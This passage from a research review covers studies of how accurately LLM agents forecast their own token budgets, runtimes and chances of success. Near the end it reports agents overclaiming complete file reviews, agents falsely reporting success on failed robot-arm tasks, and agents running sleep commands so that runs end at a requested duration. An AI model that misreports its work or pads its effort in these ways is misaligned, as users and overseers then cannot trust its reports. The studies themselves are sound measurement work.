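| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 23% | 46% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 37% | 45% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 21% | 9% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% | 21% | 36% | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | 7% | 0% | 11% | 17% |

These rates are low, but they can't be treated as coverage of a 90% interval, because the model was told to give the tightest range that still contained the true value, with no confidence level specified. Ouyang and colleagues' 53% is clearer evidence of overconfidence because they specified the percentages.

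The models that did the tasks best weren't always the best forecasters. On SWE-bench, Opus 4.7 solved 72% of the problems and GPT-5.2 Instant solved 58%, but GPT-5.2 Instant's predicted ranges contained the actual figure more often.

When the ranges missed, they were usually too low. This was true for all 20 model-environment pairs and at every stage of the run, although ranges that were too high became more common towards the end. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. The form of the question may explain part of the bias. A model that predicts the task can be finished has to give a range within the budget, so the range will be too low if the run exceeds the budget.

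The models were also slow to detect failure. On runs that failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after the agent had spent 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would have saved little of the budget.

### Stopping when the agent answers "impossible"

Even a late warning can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended at the first prediction of "impossible". On failed runs, this would have saved 28% of the tokens with Opus 4.7 and 64% with GPT-5.2 Instant, with the other models in between. They estimated that the success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

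The share of good runs stopped by mistake is probably higher than the models' false-alarm rates, which range from 2.2% for Opus 4.7 to 6.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant. Those rates are shares of checkpoints, not runs, and a single false alarm is enough to end a run. If a good run passes ten checkpoints, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, it has an 18% chance of being stopped.

The false-alarm rates also seem to include checkpoints where a false alarm was impossible. In Warehouse, GPT-5.2 Instant's rate of 14% comes from 176 false alarms at 1,279 checkpoints. But only 64 runs could meet their targets, and with 12 turns each they had at most 768 checkpoints. The rate on those runs must have been at least 23%.

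The results on SWE-bench are more encouraging for coding agents. No model raised a false alarm at any of its 512 checkpoints, and stopping early saved between 7% (Qwen3) and 51% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the tokens on failed runs. The samples are small, however. Gemini's saving came from stopping 12 of 20 failed runs, and Qwen3's from stopping 5 of 40. In Search-R1, most runs were so short that there was almost nothing to save. These savings don't account for the tokens used to ask the question after every turn, which in a live run would mean sending the conversation an extra time.

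### Training a model to forecast its budget

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast budgets in Sokoban. They first fine-tuned it on 794 examples with correct answers. Its accuracy in judging whether a run could finish within budget rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The test set was split evenly between the two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The model was probably failing at first to answer in the required form, and some of the gain came from learning that form.

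The ranges improved less. Fine-tuning raised the share that contained the true value from 10.5% to between 26% and 53%, depending on how wide the ranges in the training examples were. Training on much wider ranges, which extended 1,000 tokens either side of the true value, raised it to about 90% or more, but a 2,000-token range is of little use when the whole budget is 2,500.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for tight ranges that contained the true value. In the best case, coverage rose from 37% to 47%, and the median error of the range's midpoint fell from 54% to 28%. Starting from a different fine-tuned version, the same training cut coverage from 53% to 13%. When training started without fine-tuning, the model learned to answer "impossible" every time.

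Results varied widely across the other environments. After both stages of training, the predicted ranges contained the true value 57% of the time in Search-R1 and 79% for spending in Warehouse. On SWE-bench, they never contained it, and barely half of the answers were correctly formatted.

The forecasting skill also carried over poorly to a new environment. Models trained in Sokoban and tested in Search-R1, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of their score from the training environment, and at best 10.5% of their predicted ranges contained the true value. The models may have learned mainly how much a typical run uses in one environment, which would help a company only if its agents keep doing the same kind of work.

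### Why minutes come out too high and tokens too low

Agents in these tests mostly underestimated how many tokens they would use, while agents in the timing studies mostly overestimated how long they would take. This is odd because agents spend much of their running time producing tokens, so an agent that underestimates its tokens should also underestimate its time.

Differences between models can't fully explain why some tests found overestimates and others underestimates, because GPT-5 overestimated its time in Garikaparthi's study and underestimated its tokens in Bai and colleagues'. The tasks also differed, since Garikaparthi's took GPT-5 about a minute at most, while Bai and colleagues' involved finding and fixing bugs in large projects. But the length of a task doesn't determine whether agents overestimate or underestimate, even though people tend to overestimate short tasks and underestimate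 long ones. Lin and colleagues found token forecasts that were too low even in Search-R1, where Opus 4.7 needed fewer than two turns on average, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that time forecasts were mostly too high across tasks that ranged from exam questions to jobs lasting hours.

The growth of the conversation explains why input forecasts can be so far off, but not why agents also underestimate other tokens. Bai and colleagues' agents underestimated output tokens, which don't accumulate in this way. On SWE-bench, Lin and colleagues counted only the new tokens in each turn, leaving out the resent history, and the forecasts were still too low. The agents must therefore be overlooking something besides the repeated input, perhaps the extra rounds of searching and repair.

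When agents predict minutes, one likely source of error is their training text, in which people describe how long work takes them. Models may start from those figures. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Fable 5 expected a skilled professional to take about four times as long as it would, and GPT-5.6 Sol expected about three times as long. So the agents don't simply repeat a human's time, but they may not reduce it enough. On short tasks, where their overestimates were largest, they expected no advantage over a person.

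People rarely measure their work in tokens, so a model has no comparable figure to start from. That would explain why one worked example improved the forecasts so much. It doesn't by itself explain why the forecasts are too low, since a model with no idea of the answer could just as well guess too high. They would be too low if the agent added up the steps of an imagined plan, because the total would leave out unplanned steps.

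These two errors can occur together. Suppose an agent expects to need 20 rounds but takes 40, at 15 seconds each, and so finishes in ten minutes. If it assumes a round takes a minute, as it might for a quick person, it will forecast 20 minutes, twice the actual time. If each round adds 3,000 tokens and rereads all the earlier ones, the agent will forecast 630,000 input tokens but use 2.46 million. The agent underestimates the number of rounds in both forecasts, but in the time forecast it overestimates the length of each round by a larger factor.

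This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it. Bai and colleagues told their agents to think about how many tool calls they would need, but didn't require them to include the number in their answer. Their agents also inspected the code before forecasting, whereas Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's main test gave agents only the task's text. Inspection probably doesn't explain the low token forecasts, since more information made Sol's time forecasts longer in a preliminary test.

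Researchers could settle whether the opposite errors are real by having the same agents forecast both minutes and tokens, then checking both forecasts against the same runs. As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published such a test. Ouyang and colleagues recorded how long their runs took but asked agents to forecast only tokens, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked only for minutes.

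If one agent made both errors on the same runs, differences in models and tasks could no longer explain them. Dividing the agent's token forecast by its time forecast would also show the speed it assumes. Fable 5.1 writes about 80 tokens a second, but if it forecast 15 minutes and 5,000 output tokens for a task with little waiting for tools, it would be assuming fewer than six tokens a second. Asking the agent to forecast the number of rounds as well would show whether it had misjudged how much work the task needed or only how fast it works.

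## Tests of agents predicting whether they will succeed

An agent can finish quickly because it works efficiently or because it stops before the job is done. In the ProgramBench tests by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, GPT-5.6 Sol usually stopped after about thirty minutes and scored 82.0% on average. Opus 5 worked about three times as long and scored 96.8%. A forecast of thirty minutes for Sol would have correctly predicted when it would stop, but not how long it would take to produce a working program.

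Failed runs also add to the time a user waits. Suppose each run takes ten minutes and has a 35% chance of success, which was GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. If every attempt has the same chance, a user who checks each result and starts again after a failure will need 2.9 runs on average, or 29 minutes. The agent estimated its chance of success at 73%, which would imply 14 minutes. Even with a perfect forecast of how long each run takes, the user could wait about twice as long as expected.

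### From trivia questions to tasks with many steps

Research on such predictions began with models that only answered questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict the chance that they would answer a trivia question correctly. The target for each training question was the share of correct answers the model gave in 30 attempts. On new trivia questions, the largest model's forecasts were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86.

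The skill carried over to some kinds of task better than others. After training only on trivia, the same model had an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic, but 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on completing stories. Its probabilities on unfamiliar tasks were often far off, and mostly too low, whereas agents' forecasts in later tests have been too high.

A model can score well on such a test by recognising hard questions, without knowing anything about itself. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this with two models of the same design that had learned from different text, using questions that only one of the two could answer. Each model rated its chance of being right about six percentage points higher on the questions it could answer than on those only the other could. The models therefore had some knowledge of their own abilities, but not much.

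Current models are fairly well calibrated on single questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of questions correctly with an expected calibration error of 0.07. But an agent's success also depends on the actions it takes. For example, an agent can know every fact that a bug fix requires and still fail because it never opens the right file or it stops before running the tests.

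### Choosing jobs when failure costs money

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments in which models predicted their success at tasks rather than at answering questions. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families stated their chance of solving each task in one attempt, after a warning that failure would be a very costly mistake. All of them predicted more successes than they achieved. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to distinguish the tasks better, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

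The researchers turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its forecast. The results may therefore understate how well the models forecast when they can reason first.

In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. Each job was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could see all its earlier offers, decisions and results, and its instructions were to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The experiment used 512 sequences of nine offers, with a 50% chance that the model could do any given job. A model that accepted every job would therefore earn nothing on average, and one that accepted only the jobs it could do would average 50 cents per offer.

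By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many jobs as before and roughly broke even. The later Sonnets and GPT-4.5 improved considerably, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model fully corrected its overconfidence, and even at the ninth offer, all of them predicted success more than half the time on average.

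The models that earned more did so mostly by declining the jobs they had always rated lowest. They became only slightly better at telling easy jobs from hard ones, as measured by AUROC. For example, a model that accepts half the jobs and succeeds at 70% of them makes 20 cents per offer. With the same ranking of jobs, it would earn nothing if it were so confident that it accepted all of them.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions made sense given their forecasts. Each model fairly consistently accepted jobs when its stated chance of success was above some threshold. The models were risk-averse, so a small fall in confidence led them to decline many more jobs. Their bad decisions came mainly from forecasts that were too high, which suggests that better forecasts would directly improve their choices.

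The choice of tasks limits what this experiment can show about self-knowledge. To get a 50% success rate for every model, the researchers combined 271 tasks that all the original models had solved with 193 that all of them had failed. A model could therefore predict well by recognising tasks that are hard for all models, even if it couldn't identify its own weaknesses.

### Forecasts before, during and after the work

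Kaddour and colleagues tested longer tasks, using 100 software problems from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes an average of 107 lines across four files. Three models each attempted every problem, and separate agents built on the same model as the one attempting it estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the estimating agent could read the code but not run it. During the work, it saw the record of the run so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch.

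The table gives the average forecast, followed by the AUROC.

| When the agent forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeeded) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% succeeded) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| After 25% of the steps | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| After 50% of the steps | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| After 75% of the steps | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
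| After the work | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

The reviewing agents greatly overestimated the quality of the finished patches. Gemini's forecasts before the work were even less accurate. They averaged a 99% chance of success, so they gave almost no information about which tasks were difficult.

Judging by their Brier scores, these forecasts would be of little help to a user. Forecasts made before the work scored 0.33 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.77 for Gemini and 0.34 for Opus 4.5. Those made after it scored 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, respectively. All six scores are worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would get, because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Of all the forecasts for tasks that failed, 62% gave at least a 70% chance of success.

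For all three models, the AUROC was higher for forecasts made before the work than for those made after it, even though reading the patch should have improved the later forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch makes the reviewing agent more confident and draws its attention away from what makes the task hard. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of successfully adding a new dark-mode setting to a web browser, because the fix depended on the exact name of an option that it couldn't look up. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

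The explanation is plausible, but the difference between the two forecasts may be due to chance. GPT-5.2-Codex had only 35 successes and Gemini only 22, so each AUROC is very uncertain. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for the forecast made before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for the one made after it. If the two forecasts were equally good, the earlier one would still score higher in all three comparisons about one time in eight. The overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance, but the study is too small to reliably rank the methods by how well they separate successes from failures.

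Favouring their own work can't be the main reason models overrate their patches. In a smaller test with 25 patches, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini each overrated both their own patches and the other's. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, though some of that gap may have been justified, since it succeeded more often. Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than its own, by 19 points.

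### Confidence that rises or falls during a run

If a forecast improved as the work went on, a user could stop a failing run early. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether forecasts improve in this way, using 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified. After each tool call, the agent estimated its chance of fixing the problem within its limit of 70 calls. The researchers told the agent that they were judging the accuracy of its estimates, not its fixes.

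All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose faster on problems they went on to solve than on problems they went on to fail. Early in a run, this difference helped to separate the two groups. Later, confidence was high in both, and the AUROC fell below its starting value. Most OpenAI models became somewhat better at separating successes from failures, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the task, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the rest.

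In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the agents' confidence usually fell during a run, dropping in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Opus 4.5's. It fell by about the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed, so the drop is not good evidence that an agent had noticed it was in trouble. Opus 4.5's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). A user who stopped the runs with the steepest falls would have lost more successful runs than by stopping the same number at random.

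The two studies may have reached different results because Barkan's team asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour's team asked a separate agent to look at an unfinished run and consider whether there were signs of confusion. The agent doing the work may have read each completed step as progress, and the observer may have been rating how unfinished the work looked. As an observer, Opus 4.5 gave an average forecast of 17% after three-quarters of the steps, below its true success rate, and 61% once the patch was complete. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is a guess.

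Neither pattern gives a user a good reason to stop a run, though the "impossible" judgements in Lin and colleagues' budget tests saved tokens on runs that failed.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

A reviewer who asks whether a patch is correct may look for reasons to say yes. Kaddour and colleagues therefore tried an adversarial review, in which the agent had to search for bugs and gaps before giving its forecast. One patch that failed was meant to add a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer thought the one-line change was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The adversarial reviewer gave it 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

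On average, adversarial review lowered forecasts by 12 to 15 points and improved calibration for all three models. But lowering every forecast improves an overconfident forecaster's calibration even if the reviewer finds no real bugs. The search for bugs adds information only if forecasts fall further for patches that fail than for patches that work. Adversarial review also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 per patch compared with $0.23.

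| Model | Average fall for working patches | Average fall for failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by almost the same amount in both groups, so searching for bugs lowered its confidence without helping it tell the two groups apart. The rescaling described earlier, which used the same reviews and a record of past results, cut its calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for adversarial review. Adversarial review is still an improvement for users who don't have such a record.

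For Gemini and Opus 4.5, the forecasts fell further when the patch was bad, as expected if the reviewer was finding real bugs. But differences this large would appear by chance about 18% of the time for Gemini and 9% for Opus 4.5, so these hundred tasks only suggest that adversarial review helps the two models tell good patches from bad ones.

### Three models with the same wrong answer

In one test, a user who trusted the models' forecasts whenever they agreed would usually have been misled. Kaddour and colleagues counted a forecast above 50% as a prediction of success and compared the predictions that the three models made before starting work. The models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but their shared prediction was correct on only 13% of those.

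The three models agreed so often largely because they nearly always predicted success. Gemini's forecasts, for example, averaged 99%. The 13% is lower than any one model's success rate, probably because an agreement counted as correct only if all three models succeeded. Even so, asking a second and third model would have made the user more confident without providing much more information.

Adversarial review made the models agree less often, but their agreements were more likely to be correct. They agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Per hundred tasks, correct agreements rose from about 11 to about 17, while wrong ones fell from about 76 to 27.

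### Scores that agents give themselves

A large task can also partly succeed. In their ProgramBench studies, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to score their finished work from 0 to 100 and compared those scores with the results of hidden tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overrated their work by 20 points on average. Their scores had little relation to how well each program worked, and they often gave themselves about 80 when the real score was much lower.

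Sol, one of the two newer models in the study, also overrated its work, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s when the real score was below 50. The other, Opus 5, usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 on two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

Opus 5 may appear underconfident simply because it is better at the task than Opus 4.8. If both models habitually answered about 85, Opus 4.8 would be overconfident by 20 points, since it passed 65% of the tests on average, while Opus 5 would be underconfident by 12, since it scored almost 97%.

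The wording of the question could also have affected the scores. The older models gave their scores at the end of the task and had to base them on their "sense of effort", which could mean how hard they had tried. Opus 5 and Sol answered a separate question afterwards about how well they had done. A follow-up question may lead a model to suspect that something is wrong, but that can't by itself explain Opus 5's low scores, because Sol answered the same question and still overrated itself.

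When the work went very badly, both newer models' estimates only partly reflected this. For php-src, the source code of the PHP programming language, they estimated scores of around 70, but the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

### Has overconfidence shrunk?

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports the best recent test of forecasts that agents make before starting a task. The test covered GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights, and two small models on command-line tasks from two benchmarks. Each model attempted every task 32 times, which gave a much more precise estimate of its real chance of success than a single run would.

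| Model | Success rate, easier benchmark | Overconfidence | Success rate, harder benchmark | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2's gap of 13 to 15 points is much smaller than the 35 to 77 points that Kaddour's team found for forecasts made before the work. But a model that succeeds more often has less room to be overconfident. At a success rate of 73%, a forecast of 100% for every task would be only 27 points too high, so GLM-5.2's gap on the easier benchmark is about half the largest possible. Opus 4.5's gap of 37 points in the earlier study was also about half its maximum of 73. The forecasts are closer to the truth mainly because the models now succeed more often.

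GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier benchmark was 0.21. A user with a record of past runs could have done at least as well by always forecasting the model's average success rate, which would have scored 0.20 or better. One task from the harder benchmark was to set up a web connection that checks users' login tokens. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times, so the small model can sometimes predict that it will probably fail.

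Newer models can give useful judgements of their finished work, at least with help from past results. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, state their confidence in completed work and then revise it using the outcomes of their similar past tasks. Excluding the 10% of agent runs with the lowest revised confidence raised the success rate by up to 8.7 percentage points. This doesn't show that the models' unaided judgement has improved, because the revised confidence was partly based on past results.

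An AUROC across many tasks reflects both an agent's ability to recognise which tasks it will fail and its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to forecast success and found that it learned the first skill but had more difficulty with the second. A user deciding whether to accept a particular patch needs the second skill.

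Forecasts can be well calibrated yet poor at separating successful runs from failed ones. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating whether completed runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 had succeeded. One method, based on the probability another model assigned to the agent's last action, appeared well calibrated but ranked the runs little better than chance. The paper's own method breaks the claim that the task is done into smaller claims, estimates the probability of each and multiplies the results. For example, if ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the whole task has only a 60% chance of being done. This method produced better calibrated forecasts than asking for one overall probability, though the model making the estimates was often not the one that had done the task.

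None of these studies asked the strongest models of late 2026 to estimate their probability of success before starting a task. *CodeActionBench* (2026) provides some evidence on what such models report afterwards. Agents that controlled a robot arm had to say whether they had completed a task. Astra wrongly reported success on 15% of its failed attempts (3 of 20), compared with 34% and 27% for two agents built on Claude Opus. Astra's rate is imprecise because it failed so few times.

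Other recent agents are much less reliable, even when the answer is in their own record. The Tara Research Team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review a set of files. In 68% of the runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, its final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. This means more than half of all the reports were misleading, although the agent could have checked which files it had opened.

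## Experiments on what agents base their time estimates on

A language model has no clock, so it can estimate a duration only from its training and the text in its context. Its training data includes how long many tasks take people, and its harness can supply the current time. But as Garikaparthi points out, it can't observe how fast it is generating text or how long it has been doing so. A model would also have trouble learning its own speed, because some vendors now offer the same model at different speeds.

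Agents have more clues about elapsed time than chatbots do, because tool output can include timing information. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko searched their agents' session records and found such information in every one, such as a test suite's message that it finished in 2.34 seconds, or the dates in file listings. An agent that compares an early listing with a late one can work out roughly how long it has been running. Some harnesses give the agent the time directly. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) describes one that sets a time budget for each task and shows the agent the elapsed and remaining time at every turn.

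### Removing the clues from a finished run

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested which clues agents rely on by asking Fable 5.1, Sol and Astra how long their own finished runs had taken. The 23 tasks were ten science exam questions, ten attempts to reproduce a paper's results, and three command-line jobs. They asked twice in each of five conditions, removing more of the evidence from one condition to the next.

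| Condition | What the agent had to go on | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A copy of the finished session | The usual tools and one that reports elapsed time |
| Native | A copy of the finished session | The usual tools |
| Context-only | A copy of the finished session | None |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the session's log | None |
| Scrubbed | The rebuilt transcript without time cues or the model's encrypted reasoning | None |

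With the elapsed-time tool, the estimates were almost exact. They changed little from the native condition to the replay, so the agents didn't need their tools or the original session. Only the last step made the estimates much worse. Sol's typical miss rose from 1.07 to 5.38, Astra's from roughly 1.04 to about 2.6, and Fable 5.1's from roughly 1.4 to about 2.6. The agents had evidently been reading the time from the record, which the models in Garikaparthi's recall test couldn't do.

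Most of Sol's and Astra's error in the scrubbed condition came from the exam questions. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two.

| Agent | Typical miss, all 23 tasks | Without exam questions | Exam questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 | 1.7 | about 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.6 | 1.4 | about 6 |
| Fable 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | about 4 |

A miss by a factor of 24 can amount to only minutes, as when an agent answers an exam question in half a minute and then guesses 12 minutes. Without the reasoning, the transcript of an exam question contains little more than the question and the answer, while the transcript of a longer job still shows the commands that the agent ran. The scrubbed condition therefore removed both the time cues and much of the text, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. In 29 of its 46 scrubbed answers, Astra gave no number until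 the researchers asked again for a best estimate.

### Text length in place of a clock

An agent without time cues can still estimate how long a run took from how much happened in it. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the number of visible events in a session correlated with its runtime at 0.91 in Claude Code, but only 0.52 in Codex. The agents' own estimates after the run had correlations of 0.86 and 0.48, so the event count tracked runtime slightly better than they did. The agents may also have been judging by how much happened, but these correlations don't show whether they knew anything else about the runtime.

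Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, proposed that models infer time from length in this way, using a relation like

time = number of tokens × seconds per token

Researchers tested six open models on 300 pairs of chatbot responses with very different lengths. Each model had to judge which response in a pair had taken longer to generate, with different clues each time.

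| Clues given with the two responses | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 92% |
| A hint that time is proportional to tokens | 71% | 95% |
| Token counts | 93% | 100% |
| Timestamps that agree with the lengths | 77% | 99% |
| Timestamps showing that the longer response took less time | 27% | 99% |
| The same conflicting timestamps, with token counts | 13% | 99% |

In the last case, the token counts suggested a different answer from the timestamps, which were correct. The two models trained to reason at length before answering scored at least 94%, but the other four scored below 50%. Models can therefore connect length with time, and some rely on length even when better evidence is available.

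This is still far from showing that the models know their own speed. In the tests without timestamps, Wang and colleagues told the models that both responses came from the same model running at a constant speed. The responses were also already written, whereas an agent making a forecast has to predict how much it will write.

Two further experiments tested whether models save time when they have little of it. When a question ended with a plea for a quick answer, the models used 5% to 11% fewer tokens on average, depending on the set of questions, with little or no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may just associate "quick" with "brief". In the other experiment, four models searched a grid for a bomb before a countdown ended, and every token they wrote shortened the countdown. Two clearly wrote less per move as time ran out. But all four wrote more per move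 on average than in a version with no countdown, perhaps because the countdown made the task harder.

### Elapsed time that models ignore

An agent can know the time and still fail to act on it. If a user asks again about a share price three hours after the agent looked it up, the agent should check the price again, but it needn't do so for an airline's baggage rules. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built conversations of this kind around 76 scenarios and varied the time before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should check again or answer directly in each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which people clearly preferred one option.

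Each of the 18 models was scored by its average agreement with people on the two kinds of case, so guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the models couldn't tell how much time had passed, and the best scored just over 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. Stating the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", made no difference for most models and added at most about four points for the rest. The models' difficulty was therefore not in subtracting timestamps.

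Fewer than 4% of the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces contained a timestamp, which suggests that the models often didn't consider the time. Models checked again more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models treat the number of turns as a sign of how old the information is.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but few of the other models. Training on people's preferences greatly improved all five small models the researchers tried it on, including on scenarios outside the training data, so the models could evidently learn to use the time they were given. But these models date from 2025 or earlier. The test is also only indirect evidence about how agents forecast their own runs, because it concerns the age of information.

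### Changing whose time the question is about

Before a run starts, an agent has no record of it to read, so it must base its forecast on something else, which may be the time a person would take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in 4,100 sessions with Fable 5 and Sol. They asked how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional", changing only that phrase. To check how much wording alone matters, they also swapped "complete" for "finish", which changed the forecasts by only about 10%.

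In this experiment, Fable 5 forecast that a person would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol forecast about three times as long. Both also forecast slightly shorter times for themselves than for "a frontier AI agent". The most extreme case was rebuilding LuaJIT, software that runs programs written in Lua. Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person, about two years of full-time work.

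In explaining their forecasts for a person, the agents sometimes named the individual who had originally done the work, but for themselves they listed technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. They generally expected to be faster than people, with the advantage growing to about tenfold on long tasks. The main exception was OSWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating a desktop computer, where they expected a skilled person to be faster.

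These adjustments seem to be in the right direction but too small. On the August set of tasks, Sol's forecasts for itself were about seven times too long. If its estimates for people were accurate and the tasks were comparable, Sol was about 20 times faster than a person but forecast as if it were only three times faster. By the same calculation, Fable 5 was about 12 times faster than a person but forecast as if it were four times faster. The agents would make this kind of error if they started from a human time and adjusted it too little, as people do with an anchor, but the experiment doesn't show that they did. They could also have estimated their own time and a person's time separately, and their estimates for people could be wrong.

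### Giving the agent more information

An agent might also forecast badly because it knows too little about the task. In a preliminary study on ProgramBench, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Opus 5 and Sol for forecasts when they had only the task's text, then when they also had the program's documentation, and finally when they had a sandbox where they could try things out with tools. The extra information did not consistently reduce either model's errors, and it increased Sol's time estimates, which already tended to be too long.

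This would make sense if Sol lacked information about its own behavior rather than about the program. Sol could learn from the documentation how much there was to build, but not that it would probably stop after about thirty minutes anyway. The result resembles the effect of unpacking, in which people list the parts of a task before estimating how long it will take. Unpacking also raises forecasts whether or not they were too low.

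### Working for a set time

In the largest experiment in the study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work rather than asking them to predict how long they would take. Each agent attempted each of the 222 tasks three times, with a different requested duration each time. The requests ranged from one minute to 60 hours, and the longest request for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. The agents could check the time at any point. A run counted as on time if its duration was within 5% of the request.

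| Agent | Runs on time | Typical miss | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

When asked to work for a set time, Fable 5.1 ran too long on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The researchers attribute this to Fable 5.1 mostly working for as long as the task needs, whatever time was requested, which is a simpler explanation than Vierordt's law (people's tendency to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones). The requested time made much more difference on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. On one optimisation problem, requests for 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes.

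The agents rank differently at following a set duration than at predicting their own runtime. Fable 5.1 had the smallest typical miss when predicting, at 2.6, but the largest when following. Astra's typical miss was 2.9 when predicting and 1.18 when following. An agent with a clock can keep checking it and adjust as it works, but it has to make a forecast before there is any elapsed time to check.

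An agent can also meet the request by waiting. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks other than exam questions. In 11, Astra was still changing its result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14, it had apparently finished and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol also ran a sleep command in 3 of 13 such runs. Fable 5.1 was still working in all four of its on-time runs, but four runs are too few to support much of a conclusion.

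For nearly two-thirds of the tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest, and it rose for only about a quarter. Many tasks may therefore have had little useful work left to do. Working for the requested time doesn't show that an agent knew how much time the task required.

### Swapping the harnesses

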